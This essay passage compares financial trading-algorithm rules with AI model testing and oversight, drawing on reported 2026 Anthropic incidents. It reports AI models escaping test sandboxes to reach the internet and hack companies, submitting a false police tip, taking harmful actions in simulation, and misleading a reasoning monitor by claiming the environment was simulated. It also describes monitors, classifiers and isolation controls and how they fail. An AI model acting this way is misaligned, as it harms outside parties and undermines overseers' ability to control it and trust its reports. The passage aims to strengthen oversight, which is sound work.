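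In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban filling in forms. The site marked the tip as spam. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

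A sandbox that blocks every outside connection except those on an approved list avoids the weakness of a list of banned actions, which fails when its writer forgets one. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. The AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

Lawmakers would have to go beyond RTS 6, because a trading algorithm does not look for a way out of its simulator. OpenAI's models found a way out of theirs, so an AI sandbox must withstand attack by the software inside it. Anthropic advises outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

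Isolation does make a test less realistic. Anthropic wants a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the danger. A tester could instead give the model stored copies of websites, but these, like replayed market data, would not respond to what the model does.

### The version that people will use

Some trading firms told ESMA that they built special versions of their software to pass an exchange's certification, and Knight's losses began on the one server without the new code. In both cases, the tested software differed from the software that traded.

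AI developers have more trouble than trading firms holding the tested version fixed, because a model keeps changing during training. The model in the January incident was an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. Anthropic examined the case less deeply than the others, partly because it had trained this older model on a significantly different mix of tasks. Likewise, a clean test of an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the model that goes on sale some weeks later.

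A released AI product includes filters, instructions and monitoring as well as the model. Testers often remove these, so a hacking score can describe a configuration that no ordinary customer will use. Testing with filters that some customers will not have is more dangerous, because the score can be falsely reassuring. For example, a few partners get Claude Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards.

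Developers already publish their pre-release tests alongside each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers dangerous uses, computer use and alignment. A rule modeled on the trading rules would require each result to identify the exact version tested and list which safeguards were on or off. The Prudential Regulation Authority similarly expects banks to document material differences between the test environment and the live one. A developer could then repeat a short set of the most important tests on the final version, since repeating them all would delay each release by weeks and tempt developers to test less in the first place.

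### Many small changes

Citigroup's router failure in 2021 began with a change that staff thought was harmless, and ESMA now warns firms about small recalibrations that add up. California and the EU's Code of Practice require new reports on AI models after important changes, but the developer makes the initial decision about whether a change is important.

Laboratories re-evaluate mainly when they launch a new model. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. Its strictest retesting applies to the tasks on which it trains models. In April 2026 it froze changes to these training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before staff could use it again. This is close to the retesting duty in RTS 6, but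 it covers only the training environments. After release, the developer might still change the version customers use by loosening a filter, rewriting the system prompt or connecting the model to a new tool.

Small changes are hard to see in test scores. Suppose Wren, the invented AI model from the account of the laws, solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and each monthly update adds four more. Chance alone moves a score like this by about four tasks:

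√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4

Comparing each version with the one before would therefore show only differences that could be due to luck. After five updates Wren solves 40 tasks, twice as many as its testers reported. If the rule required a full evaluation whenever the score rose ten tasks above that of the last fully tested version, the third update would trigger one, at 32 tasks.

Past failures can also supply tests for later versions. The best trading firms in the FCA's 2025 review quickly added new periods of market stress to their simulations. Anthropic similarly built a simulated copy of the flawed hacking exercise after its incidents. In that simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic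 is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. A law could still require developers to turn every serious incident, including those at other companies, into a test for each later model.

### The whole product and not its parts

Citigroup tested each of its trading systems separately and never followed one mistaken order through all of them. An AI product is also a chain of systems. A request passes through an input filter, the model, perhaps a tool such as a web browser, and one or more monitors.

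Anthropic tested its safeguards on records of the 2026 incidents and found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, would reliably catch such behaviour. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and filters designed for coding agents would have stopped two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

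This last result is a good reason to test the product as a whole. Suppose a developer tests two safeguards separately and finds that each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks will get past both. If the same misleading reasoning gets past both, the figure could be as high as 10%, and separate tests would not show which case applies.

The EU's requirement that developers attack their own models could cover this, but a developer can meet it by attacking the model alone. An adapted rule would require testers to start a harmful task as a customer would, record which safeguard stopped it, if any, then switch off that safeguard and try again. There are too many possible tools to test every combination, so a developer would have to choose the ones that give the model the most power, such as access to payments or to a company's servers.

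### Limits that staff cannot lift

In Citigroup's trading mistake, the trader dismissed hundreds of soft warnings with a click, but hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders. *From Firms to Computation*, an AI governance paper that discusses trading limits, is one of the few published works to argue for similar limits on AI.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is a classifier, a program that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the model's action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and in August it was building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

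The traffic block resembles a hard limit in trading because it works regardless of what the model writes. The classifier has to interpret behaviour, so it can make mistakes and perhaps be persuaded. A simple rule is therefore safer where one is available. Instructions to the model are weaker than either. In the July cases, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, which was false and did not forbid anything.

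A larger difference is that AI testers often need to remove safeguards, whereas a trading firm has no good reason to trade without limits. A rule could let testers remove safeguards for named tests only, with approval from someone outside the team that wants the test. The permission would also expire, unlike Citigroup's loosening of a price threshold during the pandemic.

### Release in stages

The FCA's reviewers found in 2025 that trading firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often after small pilots. Some AI developers now voluntarily release models in stages too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first, slowed some releases and paused others. Anthropic also separates its customers by risk. The public gets Fable 5 with hacking filters, while approved partners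 can use Mythos 5 without them.

A small pilot of Heron runs in the same market, against the same traders, as the full version, but the partners chosen to test an AI model are likely to be more skilled and more honest than the public. They may find technical faults quickly but will tell the developer little about how criminals would use the model. The usual partner programme may also be too small to reveal rare failures. If a serious failure occurs once in a million conversations, a pilot with 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, and somebody would have to check the records to find it.

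RTS 6 lets firms decide when a pilot ends, and AI rules should not copy this gap. An AI rule could require developers to write down in advance the limits on the first stage, such as the number of users or the tools that agents may operate, and the evidence that will justify the next stage. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a period of hosted access beforehand could serve as the pilot.

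### An inventory with named owners

The Prudential Regulation Authority can ask a bank for a list of all its algorithms, with the owner and approval date of each. In 2018 the FCA found that some firms could not identify all their algorithms. Citigroup's list of mandatory controls omitted some important ones.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows why an AI developer would need a similar list. The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and it missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company came across these tests in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million records. A first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the scan found no other case as serious.

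With a complete list of test environments and their connections, staff could have gone straight to the right ones. The AI laws mostly organise their duties around models that developers release, or around risks from in-house use, so a test environment built by a supplier can easily drop out of sight. A useful inventory would have a row for each model version and each test environment, including unreleased models, and would record:

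- the person responsible for it
- whether it can reach the internet
- which safeguards are off, and who approved this
- the date and result of the last check

Names give a supervisor somebody to question. During its April freeze, Anthropic asked the owners of training environments to test and repair them, which it could not have done without knowing who the owners were. The main obstacle to keeping a list of environments up to date is their number. Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, so software would have to update the list.

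### Self-assessments with outside validation and deadlines

Firms' self-assessments improved most clearly in Ireland and the Netherlands, after supervisors had read and criticized them. Irish supervisors also set deadlines for fixes. AI developers' risk reports are the equivalent of these self-assessments. Yearly reports would be too infrequent for models that can gain major new abilities within a few months, and Anthropic already publishes its reports more often than that.

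The scope of these reports needs more attention. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excluded catastrophes driven mainly by people who intend harm. That was a reasonable way to start a new kind of document, but if each company chooses its own scope, readers cannot tell whether a report omits a risk because it is absent or because the company left it out of scope. A standard list of risks would help, much as ESMA's article-by-article approach does for trading firms. Developers could add their own risks to the list.

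Outside validation of AI companies is only partial. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have been critical, but they are voluntary and cover selected sections. At Citigroup, the people who checked the repairs worked from a list that may have omitted the most dangerous gap. A validator should therefore start with the company's incidents and near misses and check whether the self-assessment accounts for each one.

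Evaluation rules could require developers to meet set criteria before resuming certain work, which is stricter than setting a deadline. Anthropic did this internally in spring 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security and related work and required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier job. Most teams had met them by early summer. Citigroup, by contrast, was still working through its 59 planned actions when the crash happened. A regulator could bar a developer from running tests without safeguards until it has repaired its sandboxes.

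### Reviews that a regulator can order

Citigroup's piecemeal testing came to light in an outside review that the Prudential Regulation Authority had ordered.

In the AI case, Anthropic arranged its own reviewer, signing an agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. These terms are generous, and a company under more financial pressure might offer worse ones or none.

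The closest existing legal power is the European Commission's authority to demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. But a review of a model might not have found what went wrong at Citigroup, where the fault was in how staff worked. The July incidents were also partly about how people worked, since they came from a misunderstanding between two companies and a habit of checking only samples. An AI version of the power should therefore cover a developer's testing, monitoring and contracts as well as its models.

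Finding reviewers would be difficult because few organisations can assess a frontier model, and many of those depend on developers for work or access. A bank regulator, by contrast, can choose among established accounting and consulting firms. An AI regulator could choose reviewers from a list it has approved and pay them with money collected from the developer. It could also receive the full report and decide what to publish, so that the developer would not control the redactions.

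### Responsibility for a supplier's mistakes

BaFin held Citigroup's German subsidiary responsible for a trading system that it had outsourced to London. ESMA applies the same principle when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it. The executing firm is responsible for compliance with RTS 6, and if both firms count as trading by algorithm, both are responsible. A firm that lends clients its connection to an exchange must make sure that those clients follow the rules.

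Anthropic similarly wrote that many factors had contributed to the July incidents, but that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to practices on isolation, instructions and monitoring. These commitments are a voluntary version of what ESMA expects in trading firms' contracts.

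The link between Anthropic, Meta and Irregular points to a risk that a duty on each developer would not fully address. When several developers use the same testing company, one mistake can affect them all. A supervisor that learned of the first case could have asked the other developers at once whether they used the same environments. To do this, it would need to know who supplies whom, which is another use for the inventory.

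Copying the trading rule exactly would risk weakening outside evaluation, however. A bank is supposed to control its software supplier, but an outside evaluator should be independent of the company whose model it tests. If developers are legally responsible for everything that happens in an evaluator's sandbox, they have a good reason to dictate how it works, and could use that control to discourage awkward tests. It would be better for a public body or an industry standards group to set the safety rules for sandboxes, with evaluators responsible for following the rules and developers responsible for checking that they do.

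A day after Anthropic's disclosure, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether a group like FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers, could be the answer for frontier AI standards. It offered no detailed plan. FINRA's record is a reason for caution, because its testing advice to brokers consisted largely of practices to consider.

### The weakest features, and why they might still be worth having

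Three parts of the trading rules look like poor models for AI. One is the conformance test, which covers only the exchange of messages. The AI equivalent would be a check that a model answers in the expected form, or that a report has all its required chapters. Neither would show much about whether the model is dangerous.

Simple yes-or-no tests take little effort, and their results are hard to dispute. One such test is whether a sandbox can reach the internet, which someone could have checked in minutes before the tests that led to Anthropic's incidents. Another is whether the task has a solution. Anthropic wants testers to confirm this because a model that cannot complete its task as intended often looks for other ways to do it. A conformance test for the test environment may therefore be one of the most useful things that AI rules could take from trading, even though a conformance test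 for the model is close to useless.

The second weak feature of the trading rules is self-assessments that nobody reads. AI rules could avoid this problem more easily, because the EU's Code of Practice covers so few developers that the AI Office could read every report in full if it had enough qualified staff.

Even unread files have some value. The Dutch AFM argued that writing down controls can reveal gaps to the firm itself, and Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it had kept the records. But those records went unread for seven months while the victims knew nothing, so the argument for keeping such files also supports having somebody search them soon after each test.

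The remaining weak feature is the warning that staff can dismiss, such as the box with 711 warnings at Citigroup. AI developers have the same problem. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

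Soft warnings are still useful where nobody knows the right threshold. If every doubtful result stopped work, developers would soon raise the thresholds to get anything done, and the serious cases would pass along with the harmless ones. A warning also leaves a record that a second person can check. Suppose reviewers dismiss 700 warnings in a month and 5% of those were accurate. If somebody else re-examines 70 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is:

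1 − 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97%

AI developers could also require reviewers to write a reason for each dismissal. This would take a minute and would probably have slowed down the trader at Citigroup.
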